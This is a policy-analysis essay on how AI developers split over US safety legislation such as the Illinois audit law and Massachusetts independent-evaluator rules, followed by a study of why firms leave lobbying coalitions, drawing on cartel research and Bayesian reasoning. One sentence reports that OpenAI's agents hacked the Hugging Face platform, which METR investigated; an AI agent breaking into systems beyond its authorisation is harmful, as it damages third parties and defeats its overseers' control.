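State legislators had meanwhile begun to require outside audits. New York removed an audit requirement from its RAISE Act after months of negotiation strongly influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept one in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. CCIA and two other trade associations opposed it as premature, arguing that certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist.

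The Massachusetts Senate went further on 24 July, when it passed an economic development bill with AI rules inside it. The amendment that set these rules, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), includes an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois. It also requires each large developer to engage independent evaluators at least once every 120 days to judge how dangerous its models are. The evaluators would:

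- have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents;
- assess each type of catastrophic risk, and whether the models can automate AI research;
- say whether they disagree with the developer's own published risk report;
- publish their findings, with limited redactions.

A catastrophe here means at least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. The state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing AI. The developer would choose the evaluators and normally pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result. Evaluators would also have to certify their independence to the attorney general.

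Anthropic called a Massachusetts bill requiring independent model evaluations "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also argued that the evaluations would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. Google objected that no testing standards existed yet, so nobody could be sure what would count as compliance, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information.

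The amendment's text only partly supports OpenAI's claim about delay. It sets a maximum interval between evaluations but does not require one to finish before a release, though a company might still hold a model back if it expected a critical report. Google's objection is stronger, because companies could have to hire evaluators as early as January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to publish standards for who may act as one. Illinois gave its companies and auditors much more time.

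Money probably does not explain the split. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR needed the equivalent of $400,000 in AI use to investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Three evaluations a year at that price would total $1.2 million, less than Anthropic spends on federal lobbying in a quarter. The greater burden would be three published verdicts a year from people whom the company does not control. Anthropic markets itself as the cautious developer and may expect favorable verdicts, or it may think that the verdicts would make AI safer.

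Trade associations have opposed even the milder rule, an annual audit. In July, CCIA and SIIA (2026), the latter representing software companies, wrote to oppose the audit in an earlier version of the Massachusetts bill. A month later, OpenAI recommended such an audit as the moderate alternative. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that safety groups wrote in support of the evaluations.

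The Massachusetts House passed its own version of the economic bill without any rules on frontier AI. A committee from both chambers, including Senator Barry Finegold, the sponsor of the AI rules, has been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. If it has not finished by 5 January 2027, when the session ends, the bill fails (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

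| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Favourable after changes | Against | Against | Against | Governor's veto |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | For | Against, then welcomed it | Its trade groups objected | Mild praise after it passed | Law |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | In use |
| Overriding state laws (2025) | Against without a strong federal law | For | For | For | Senate vote of 99–1 against |
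| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | For | For | Its trade groups objected | Its trade group objected | Law |
| Evaluators (Massachusetts, 2026) | For | Against | Against | Its trade group opposed an audit rule | Still in committee |

Anthropic and OpenAI took the same side only twice, in Europe and in Illinois. In Europe the duties applied whether or not they signed, and in Illinois the auditor checks a company against standards that the company wrote itself. The two companies disagreed when outsiders would judge the danger, as in Massachusetts, or when a company might be held liable in court for harm, as under SB 1047.

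OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 does not fit this pattern, because that law requires less than the one OpenAI endorsed in Illinois. Between OpenAI's opposition to the first and its endorsement of the second, another attempt in Congress to override state laws had failed. In PYMNTS's view, Washington's inability to agree on a national framework had weakened the industry's demand that states hold off on regulating. If OpenAI concluded that state laws were coming anyway, it had good reason to back a mild one and urge other states to copy it.

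Google has taken fewer public positions on state bills than either company, partly because its trade associations take them for it. Its membership in CCIA lets it benefit from a campaign against audits while publishing a proposal that includes them. These positions are compatible, since Google can reasonably support audits under national standards and oppose them before such standards exist. But a legislator who read only Google's proposal would be misled, because Google's dues help fund the campaign against audits.

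### The joint calls of June and September 2026

The companies agreed more easily when no bill was under discussion. On 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set rules for AI. According to Competition Policy International's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and to exclude China. OpenAI's Altman asked for an international forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing". The two may have had different bodies in mind, since a standard that excludes China is hard to call globally accepted. The account of the lunch comes from anonymous sources, apart from OpenAI's briefing for reporters.

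The appeal came days after the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models. That month, executives at frontier companies told Politico that such improvised controls did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Many in the industry had donated to Trump's campaign because they expected him to leave AI alone. They now had a shared reason to ask for formal rules, because a written rule at least lets a company plan.

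In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a detailed proposal within five weeks, and it called their recommendations remarkably similar. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised Hassabis's proposal.

The second joint call came in September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that urged developers and governments to slow AI down so that safeguards could keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed it. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that Altman agreed outside evaluation should be stronger. Musk said that "Dario is right" about the pace, but was wary of a joint oversight body through which the largest companies might write the industry's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had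 been discussing such a body, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them.

Meta and Nvidia resisted Amodei's proposal. Mark Zuckerberg argued that competition and legal liability already give companies reason to make AI safe. He did not object to independent evaluation, but he did not want the whole industry to move at one speed under one set of rules. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was also cautious about a uniform slowdown, which would reduce demand for his chips. Within two weeks both had signed the White House accord, which required audits. They could sign because it left out the slowdown, the part of Amodei's proposal they had rejected.

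#### The antitrust suit

The September call led to the lawsuit in which four chatbot subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to hold back their products. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, but competitors may independently do the same thing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not only that companies behaved alike.

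The subscribers can point out that the other leaders endorsed Amodei's call on the day he made it. The companies can reply that executives who respond publicly to a public essay are not conspiring, that the executives did not all endorse the same thing, and that the law protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. If a judge lets the case go forward, the subscribers could demand internal messages, which would show whether the leaders had spoken to each other first. The talks about a joint oversight body would then become relevant too.

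The suit also makes it harder to tell how far AI companies agree. Lawyers worried about such claims will advise executives to say less about what rivals should do, so an executive's silence on a slowdown may reflect legal advice more than opinion.

### Five companies' proposals compared

By November the companies' own documents showed the differences that the joint calls had blurred. The table gives their positions on audits, blocking releases and state law, as Pielemeier and colleagues recorded them. Microsoft's entries may be out of date because they come mostly from a document it published in 2023.

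| Company | Blocking a release | Outside audits | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Assessors assigned at random | Keep it unless a federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; silent on whether it could halt a release | Every state law should require them | States legislate first and a national standard follows |
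| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded, government-supervised body | Annual; at first they check whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | A regulator would license models and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing | Critical of the current patchwork |
| Meta | No review before release; the government sees models during training | Not mentioned | Not addressed |

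All five proposals give the federal government some part in testing or overseeing powerful models, roughly as Axios had noted in July. They differ over whether anyone outside the company can block a model's release. Anthropic would give a government agency that power. Google would rather have developers certify their own models than let an official block them at discretion. Meta would give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff, but argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month."

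Anthropic's position is unusual because the government had already used such a power against it in June. A company that only wanted to avoid interference would probably not ask Congress to make that power permanent. But Anthropic might prefer an agency with defined tests and a stated threshold to another sudden order, so the proposal could both serve its commercial interests and address its stated fears.

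OpenAI's proposal makes its behaviour in Massachusetts look better than its critics might allow. OpenAI wants states to require independent audits, and audits of the Illinois kind qualify. It would leave "highly technical review" to the federal government, and that review would include the evaluations OpenAI opposed. However, the proposal does not say what should happen if the federal centre finds a model too dangerous to release.

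### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, warned in September that large companies could use safety as a pretext for rules that favour them. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Stigler's account of how industries acquire regulation is the classic statement. According to 정, the Financial Times also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to head off excessive regulation and influence the rules. Meta feared that rules applied before a model's release would favour big closed developers, which have the money and staff to comply.

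Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act respond that small companies would not have to comply, in which case the law could not raise the costs of smaller rivals. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, argued that by covering only a handful of companies, the bill lets smaller innovators spend their time building products, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

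But Anthropic and OpenAI worry more about stronger competitors than about start-ups well below the threshold. Meta is close to the frontier and would be covered, and so would a newcomer once it trained a large enough model. A fixed cost of compliance would take a much larger share of the newcomer's sales than of OpenAI's, just as legal costs under the sex-trafficking law could have burdened Etsy more than Facebook.

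Supporters can also point out that the proposals would bind the companies making them. Anthropic would have to submit its own models to the agency it wants, and it backed evaluations in Massachusetts that OpenAI and Google would rather avoid. This is good evidence against the claim that safety is only a pretext, but a rule can still burden rivals more than the company that proposed it. The problem is worse with an industry-funded overseer, because the companies that paid for it would have a say in the standards that later entrants had to meet. Musk agreed with Amodei about the danger but made much the same objection, although he also owns a company that would have to meet those standards.

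Opponents of regulation also have interests to protect. Nvidia sells more chips if AI companies keep racing, and New York's bill lost its audit clause after companies lobbied against the bill. A lawmaker who distrusts Anthropic's motives for supporting a rule has as much reason to distrust the motives of those who oppose any rule.

### What the companies pay for

Federal lobbying reports show how fast a company's spending is growing, but not which side it took. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia's $1.25 million, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Their lobbying subjects included copyright, cloud computing, defence procurement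 and cybersecurity, so only part of the money can have gone on safety rules.

Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter, nearly twice what Anthropic and OpenAI spent together, and $5.9 million in the third, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta also has many interests outside AI, so these sums cannot measure how strongly it feels about model testing. Still, of the companies that Pielemeier and colleagues compared, Meta has the fewest proposals for outside checks, and it has the largest lobbying budget among those for which figures are at hand.

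Election spending shows more, because a committee has to support or oppose somebody. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks, aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. The clearest case was Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Both networks spent heavily on his primary, which he lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

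OpenAI endorsed a state audit law within weeks of that primary, while its president, Greg Brockman, and the investors were the main source of the network's money. An outsider cannot tell whether Brockman disagrees with his company's policy team or the company welcomes having allies on both sides. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an audit bill would probably pay more attention to what happened to Bores than to OpenAI's endorsement.

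Anthropic's political spending is consistent with its public statements. It gave $20 million to a group linked to Public First, the network that supports tighter rules. Beale (2026) reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that the company's employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees while legislators there were considering the evaluation rules. Those were personal gifts, and the donors may have had reasons unrelated to the rules.

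Voters would have learned little about AI policy from some of the advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", and another a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". This makes sense for donors who want allies in both parties and know their cause is unpopular. It also means a candidate's victory would not show that voters agreed with the donors.

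Leading the Future's money became harder to follow as the election approached. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised Sledge's analysis, reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog group alleged this broke disclosure rules. By 26 October the network had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and reported $34 million in hand.

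Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, and so did their biggest general-election bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, the rival network, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won the House that year, so many of those Republicans might have lost whoever had paid for their advertisements.

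## What predicts that a firm will leave a coalition

By the end of 2026 AI companies had divided over bills in California, Massachusetts and Congress, much as chemical, car and tobacco companies had divided over earlier rules. Lawmakers would like to know which company will change sides next, and when. In principle a firm stays in a coalition as long as the benefits of membership outweigh the drawbacks, but outsiders cannot see most of these, so they have to rely on outward signs.

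### Six signs that an outsider can score

An outsider can look for each of these signs in the three years before a firm moved:

- Market position: the firm's share or rank has clearly changed, or it has entered a business that the rule affects differently.
- Cheap compliance: the firm has a product, a technology or an exemption that lets it meet the rule for much less than its competitors.
- Settled outcome: a vote, court ruling or treaty has made the rule look almost certain to pass or to fail.
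- Change of government: a president or majority that promised to change the policy has won power.
- Drafted text: a general aim has become a bill, treaty or regulation that specifies who must do what.
- Outside pressure: investors, employees or customers have publicly asked the firm to move.

A sign counts as "before" if the public could have known about it when the firm left. It counts as "after" if it only came out afterward, for example in an executive's recollections or in the terms of a law that the firm later negotiated. The distinction matters because it is easy to find a reason for a departure after it has happened.

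A standard textbook model gives a rough estimate of how much less compliance must cost a firm than its competitor for the firm to profit from a rule. When two firms sell the same product and choose how much to make, a rule raises one firm's profit only if it adds more than twice as much to the competitor's cost per unit as to its own. Suppose a licensing law adds 1 to Alder's cost per drone. If it adds 1.5 to Birch's, Alder's market share rises, but customers buy fewer drones and Alder's profit falls. If it adds 3 to Birch's, Alder's profit rises. A small cost advantage is therefore not enough to make a firm want a costly rule, which helps explain why most firms in an industry usually oppose one.

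A firm may also discover late that a policy gives it an advantage. In 2004, Xcel Energy, the largest electricity company in Colorado, opposed a state requirement to use renewable energy. It then found that the requirement burdened its competitors' older gas plants more heavily, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

### What studies of many firms have found

Political scientists have looked for some of these signs in larger sets of firms. Older theories explained tariffs by differences between industries, but Kim (2017), in *Political Cleavages within Industry*, found that much of the variation in American tariffs is between products of the same industry. In the lobbying reports of publicly traded manufacturers, Kim also found that productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products were distinctive. An exporter with a distinctive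 product keeps most of the benefit of a tariff cut and can afford to lobby alone, while an exporter of an ordinary commodity shares the benefit with every other exporter and so has reason to let the others pay for the lobbying.

Iain Osgood's *The Breakdown of Industrial Opposition to Trade* (2017) reached a similar conclusion from industries' attitudes to fifteen American trade agreements. Where products varied more, firms that favoured trade were more likely to support an agreement on their own. Both studies suggest that a united front is less secure when its members sell different things, even if they belong to the same industry. Neither followed a single coalition over time, so they are better evidence about which industries divide than about when a particular firm leaves.

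Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, combined two of the signs in a typology of companies' strategies on environmental rules. A firm that expects to lose from a rule opposes it when regulatory pressure is low and hedges when pressure is high. A firm that expects to gain supports the rule when pressure is high and otherwise may not take part. Hedging here includes accepting a rule in order to soften it, as well as backing both sides. The typology is useful for sorting cases, but it does not measure how often firms use each strategy.

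*Breaking ranks* (Drahos 2025) is the closest study of a single coalition over time. It covers the American oil and gas industry's positions on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. The Obama administration regulated methane from new facilities in 2016, the Trump administration repealed the rule, and the Biden administration restored it. Because the rule itself stayed much the same, something else must have changed the companies' positions. Drahos did 71 confidential interviews, 28 with people from oil and gas companies and their trade associations, and read thousands of pages of internal documents.

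Under Obama, more than thirty companies publicly opposed the rule or asked for something weaker, and none publicly supported it, although a few did in private. Executives told Drahos that companies that broke ranks were treated as "heretics", got calls from other chief executives and risked exclusion from trade association meetings. Companies needed those associations for other fights. Many also feared that conceding anything would bring more regulation, because the rule for new facilities obliged the government to write another for existing facilities, which were far more numerous.

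The industry split under Trump, when twelve companies, beginning with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor, publicly asked for federal regulation while most of the industry backed the repeal. By then methane leaks had become cheaper to find and fix, and the large companies were already fixing many of theirs. Companies that worked in several states also wanted to replace a patchwork of state rules. Investor pressure had grown quickly. In late 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets supported a letter on methane, and in August 2019, 140 investors with over $5.5 trillion supported a similar statement. Some competitors thought the large companies wanted to drive smaller ones out of business, which executives at the large companies denied.

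Under Biden the industry reunited, this time in support of federal methane regulation. Democrats controlled Congress and needed only a simple majority to restore the rule, and the courts had settled whether the government could regulate methane. The American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association, then announced its support for regulation, partly to get a say in the details. Four more companies did the same.

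Low compliance costs and outside pressure thus divided the industry, and a settled outcome reunited it. The settled outcome also led companies that still disliked the rule to change their public position, so their support in 2021 would have been a poor guide to what they would do under the next president. Drahos treats reputation as a real motive because a large company suffers when its worst competitors leak. That is plausible, but the executives were recalling events from several years earlier, and they had good reason to prefer this explanation to a wish to drive out competitors.

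### How 21 departures score

The table scores the splits and changes of position described so far, including some in which the firm never resigned from anything.

| Firm, position it left, year | Market position | Cheap compliance | Settled outcome | Change of government | Drafted text | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFC makers, 1988 | – | Before | Before | – | Before | – |
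| BP, Global Climate Coalition, 1996 | – | – | After | – | – | After |
| Liggett, tobacco front, 1996 | – | After | Before | – | – | – |
| Ford and others, Global Climate Coalition, 1999–2000 | – | – | Before | – | Before | Before |
| Philip Morris, tobacco front, about 2000 | – | After | – | – | – | – |
| BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar, US Climate Action Partnership, 2010 | – | – | Before | Before | Before | – |
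| Google, strict net neutrality, 2010 | Before | – | Before | Before | – | – |
| Microsoft, groups opposed to Google, 2016 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Netflix, active support for net neutrality, 2017 | Before | – | Before | Before | – | – |
| Facebook, full Section 230 immunity, 2017 | – | – | After | – | Before | – |
| ExxonMobil and others, methane front, 2018–20 | – | Before | – | Before | Before | Before |
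| Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen, carmakers' front, 2019 | – | – | – | Before | Before | – |
| GM, case against California, 2020 | – | Before | Before | Before | Before | – |
| Microsoft and Uber, Internet Association, 2021 | – | – | – | – | Before | – |
| OpenAI, call for federal licensing, 2025 | – | – | – | Before | Before | – |
| Anthropic, split over overriding state laws, 2025 | – | – | – | Before | Before | – |
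| Meta, European code of practice, 2025 | – | – | – | – | Before | – |
| Anthropic, promise to pause, 2026 | – | – | – | Before | – | – |
| Meta, open models, 2026 | Before | After | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, opposition to state safety laws, 2026 | – | – | Before | – | Before | – |
| OpenAI and Google, split over Massachusetts evaluators, 2026 | – | – | – | – | Before | – |

Some entries are debatable. Another scorer might say that Liggett's court cases were still open in 1996, or that Ford's work on hydrogen cars counted as cheap compliance. But changing a few scores would not alter the main pattern. Of the 21 departures, 13 came after text had been drafted, 9 after a change of government, and 8 after the outcome was settled. Only 3 came after the firm's market position had changed, 3 after compliance had become cheap, and 2 after investors, staff or customers had publicly pressed the firm.

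Of all the predictors, low compliance costs are the one that hindsight exaggerates most. Philip Morris's support for regulation looks shrewd now because the 2009 law protected products already on the market, but nobody could have read that clause in 2000. Liggett was exempted from most of the 1998 payments only after it had changed sides. Meta's intention to sell its best model became clear only when it kept the weights to itself. For BP, the evidence about employees and expected regulation comes largely from an adviser who explained the decision later.

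Changes in market position predict departures poorly, partly because some firms' positions had not changed. Philip Morris and Liggett were already at opposite ends of their industry, so an outsider would have learned more from their rank than from recent changes in their market share.

None of the six signs preceded Microsoft's withdrawal from the groups that campaigned against Google. New chief executives had taken over at both companies and made peace. The table also omits a likely cause of Facebook's change over the sex-trafficking bill, the company's poor standing in Congress after hearings on a different subject. Drahos includes relations with politicians among the pressures on a firm, and found that some oil companies kept quiet about the repeal of the methane rule to avoid offending the Trump administration. Anyone who uses the six signs should therefore also check for a new chief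 executive and for unrelated trouble with the government.

### Coalitions that held

A list of departures cannot show whether the same signs are common when everyone stays. Newspapers report that a company has quit an association, but hardly ever that it has renewed its membership. Here are four cases in which members stayed:

| Firms and coalition | Market position | Cheap compliance | Settled outcome | Change of government | Drafted text | Outside pressure |
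|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil companies, methane front, 2014–16 | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Shell, US Climate Action Partnership, 2010 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Drug makers, front against price negotiation, 2003–22 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, 2023–26 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |

Drafted text was present in all four cases and a change of government in three. A lawmaker may be able to use these two signs to predict that a coalition will come under pressure, but not that a member will leave. Shell had the same scores as BP and ConocoPhillips in 2010, but it stayed when they left. A change of government is also too common in the United States to be much of a warning. About 60 percent of the time since January 2009 has been within three years of a new president taking over from the other party.

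Cheap compliance is the only predictor absent from all four cases in which no firm left. It preceded only three of the departures, so it would have missed most of them, but it may produce fewer false alarms than the other predictors. Four hand-picked cases are not enough to settle this, and one of them, the methane front of 2014–16, was less united than it looked because some members privately wanted the rule.

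#### The drug makers

American drug makers opposed government price negotiation for far longer than any AI coalition has existed. In 2003 Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and barred the government from negotiating prices with manufacturers. The companies' main trade association, PhRMA, defended that arrangement for nearly two decades. In 2007 and 2019 the House of Representatives passed bills requiring negotiation, but neither became law. In 2009 PhRMA offered the Obama administration about $80 billion in savings over ten years, and the 2010 health reform left the ban in place.

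PhRMA's members were rivals whose fortunes changed as patents expired and new drugs succeeded, but their shared interests mattered more. Nearly all of them sold patented drugs to Medicare patients, and a lower price for one company's cancer drug would not bring it another company's customers. No member could comply at low cost while its competitors struggled. PhRMA also had only a few dozen members, so each contribution mattered, and it kept winning. A company had little reason to settle with the government on its own while the group's joint opposition was working.

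Medicare drug price negotiation became law in August 2022, starting with ten of the program's costliest drugs. The law treated companies unevenly, since conventional pills could face a negotiated price about nine years after approval, while drugs made from living cells had about thirteen years. AbbVie, Teva and AstraZeneca all left PhRMA within a year. But AstraZeneca and Teva later sued the government over the negotiations, as several remaining members did, so the industry's opposition changed very little in practice.

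The companies began to make separate deals in 2025, when President Trump demanded price cuts from 17 of them and threatened tariffs on imported medicines. Pfizer reached an agreement in September, and 14 of the 17 had one by the end of the year, generally in return for tariff relief. These agreements show how a government can get concessions from a united industry by bargaining with each firm in private and offering it something its rivals might not get. They did not concern Medicare negotiation, which the industry still opposed.

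#### How rare departures are

Even a good warning sign that a firm will leave will usually be a false alarm, because most members stay in any one year. At least 11 companies left the Global Climate Coalition between October 1996 and March 2000, when it had between 45 and 70 members. That is about one member in twenty each year, even though the period is remembered for the coalition's collapse.

Suppose a firm has a 5 percent chance of leaving in the coming year, and some sign appears before half of all departures but also in a quarter of the years in which a firm stays. Among 1,000 such firms, 50 will leave, 25 of them after showing the sign. Of the 950 that stay, about 238 will also show it. A firm that shows the sign therefore has a 25 in 263 chance of leaving, or just under 10 percent. That is nearly double the original risk, but a lawmaker who predicted the firm's departure would still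 be wrong about nine times in ten.

### How long cartels last and why they end

Economists have measured the lifespans of price-fixing cartels more thoroughly than anyone has measured those of lobbying coalitions. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares studies that together cover more than a century. Cartels lasted about five years on average across the studies, with averages ranging from 3.7 years for international cartels between the world wars to 10 years for legal Japanese export cartels. But many cartels collapsed in less than a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few survived for decades.

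Their review also shows how much the choice of cases can distort estimates of how long cartels last. In 19 industries that scholars had studied individually, the average cartel lasted 14 years, though the median was only six. Levenstein and Suslow suspected that scholars preferred industries with long or eventful histories of collusion. Writers on lobbying probably have the opposite bias, because a public quarrel makes a better story than a coalition that lasts twenty years without incident.

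In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), the same economists estimated what shortens a cartel's life. They used 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Their statistical model is:

**risk of ending this year = baseline risk × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)**

Each *x* is a feature of the cartel, such as whether a trade association helped to run it, and each *b* measures how much that feature raises or lowers the risk that the cartel will end. For example, a feature that doubles the risk would raise a 10 percent chance of ending this year to 20 percent. Together, the cartels in the sample were active for 654 years, so about one in eight ended each year. The study estimated the risk that the authorities would break up a cartel separately from the risk that it would end on its own, and counted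 a cartel as ending on its own if a member voluntarily confessed.

A cartel was more likely to end on its own if:

- one member earned too little to cover the interest on its debts;
- members had retaliated against one of their number for cheating;
- it had no agreed way to compensate members that sold less than their quota;
- no trade association helped to run it.

The number of members made no difference, and Levenstein and Suslow noted that every earlier comparison of many cartels had found the same. Recessions, exchange rates and general interest rates did not matter either, though the evidence on interest rates is mixed. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) analysed more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found more break-ups when real interest rates were high, presumably because firms became less patient.

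Two of these results seem to carry over to lobbying. Liggett, the poorest of the large cigarette makers, was the least able to wait for a common defence to succeed. The US Climate Action Partnership had agreed on an emissions cap without a way to compensate members that did badly when Congress divided the permits. The finding about retaliation is harder to apply, since a lobby has few ways to punish its members. The oil companies' treatment of "heretics" may have helped them stay united under Obama, whereas cartels that punished their members tended to be in trouble already.

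A firm that belongs to several coalitions can also choose which one to betray. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under investigation for fixing vitamin prices, told the European authorities about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. It did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, a chemical whose only two producers were both members. Levenstein and Suslow point out that the methionine cartel had stopped being profitable, because a large competitor had refused to join, while the methylglucamine cartel was still successful. A confession can thus be a sign that the coalition was already worth little to the firm that confessed. Similarly, BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the climate partnership when its bill was failing.

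All 81 cartels had ended and been caught, so the averages may not hold for cartels that remain secret. It was also difficult to date the end of a cartel, and it is at least as hard to date the end of a lobby. Members of a cartel in organic peroxides, for example, disagreed about whether it had collapsed around 1992 and started again or had only gone through a difficult period.

### Would the signs have predicted the AI realignments?

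Seven of the changes in the table involve AI companies in 2025 and 2026, and five of those followed drafted text. Anyone who expected the companies to divide when bills became specific would have been right about California, Congress, Europe and Massachusetts. But every AI company faced drafted text and a change of government throughout those two years, so these signs would have indicated which subjects would divide the companies but not which side each company would take.

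A careful reader of Meta's and Anthropic's own statements would have predicted their changes better than someone who watched the market. Meta closed its next model although it had fallen behind, which a forecaster relying on market position would not have expected. Zuckerberg had hinted at the change in his July 2025 essay. Anthropic gave a similar warning in October 2024, when it added an exception to its promise to pause.

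OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law after Congress had repeatedly failed to override state laws, which fits the idea that firms leave a coalition once the outcome looks settled. The American Petroleum Institute made a similar move on methane in 2021. But Google faced the same prospect as OpenAI and let its trade associations keep objecting, so this sign would have correctly predicted OpenAI's choice but not Google's.

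It would have been much simpler and more accurate to assume in 2024 that each company would treat later American bills as it had treated SB 1047, California's first safety bill. Anthropic, which favoured that bill after changes, would then support state safety laws and resist attempts to override them. OpenAI and Google, which opposed it, would do the reverse. This gives 12 forecasts, one for each company on SB 53, the attempts to override state laws, the Illinois audits and the Massachusetts evaluations. Eleven would have been right, if the positions of Google's trade associations count as its own, and the method would have missed only OpenAI's endorsement in Illinois.

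That score slightly overstates how well the method works, because the bills were similar and all three companies had already revealed their positions on the first. The method also would not have helped with agreements that impose no legal duty. OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter within days of its publication, and Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord about two weeks after resisting a slowdown. None of the six signs changed in that time. Government attention and the risk of being seen to refuse probably mattered more, and both can change faster than a forecaster can record them.

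## How much weight policymakers should give to industry agreement on AI

Even if lawmakers could not have predicted that OpenAI and Google would sign the open-weights letter, they still have to decide how much weight to give the signatures. They have two reasons to discount them. The companies may support a policy whether or not it is good for the public, and they may not support it for long. Lawmakers have to judge these separately because a firm can deserve a large discount for one and a small discount for the other. A company that profits from a rule will probably keep supporting it, but its support is weak evidence that the rule helps anyone else. If a chief executive supports a rule out of conviction even though it costs the company money, that is better evidence for the rule, but the next chief executive may withdraw that support.

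### What one firm's support is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an opinion:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50 percent means odds of 1 and 80 percent means odds of 4. The prior odds are the lawmaker's odds that the policy is good before hearing from the firm, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the firm would support a good policy divided by the chance that it would support one that is not good. A firm that would sign anything has a ratio of 1, so its signature should not change the lawmaker's odds.

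Suppose Dogwood and Birch, two of the invented drone makers, are deciding whether to back a licensing law, and a lawmaker thinks the law has a 50% chance of being good for the public. Dogwood dominates the market and would profit from the law, while Birch would lose money.

| What the firm does | Chance if the law is good | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Lawmaker's 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
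| Dogwood supports it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Dogwood declines | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Birch supports it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| Birch declines | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% |

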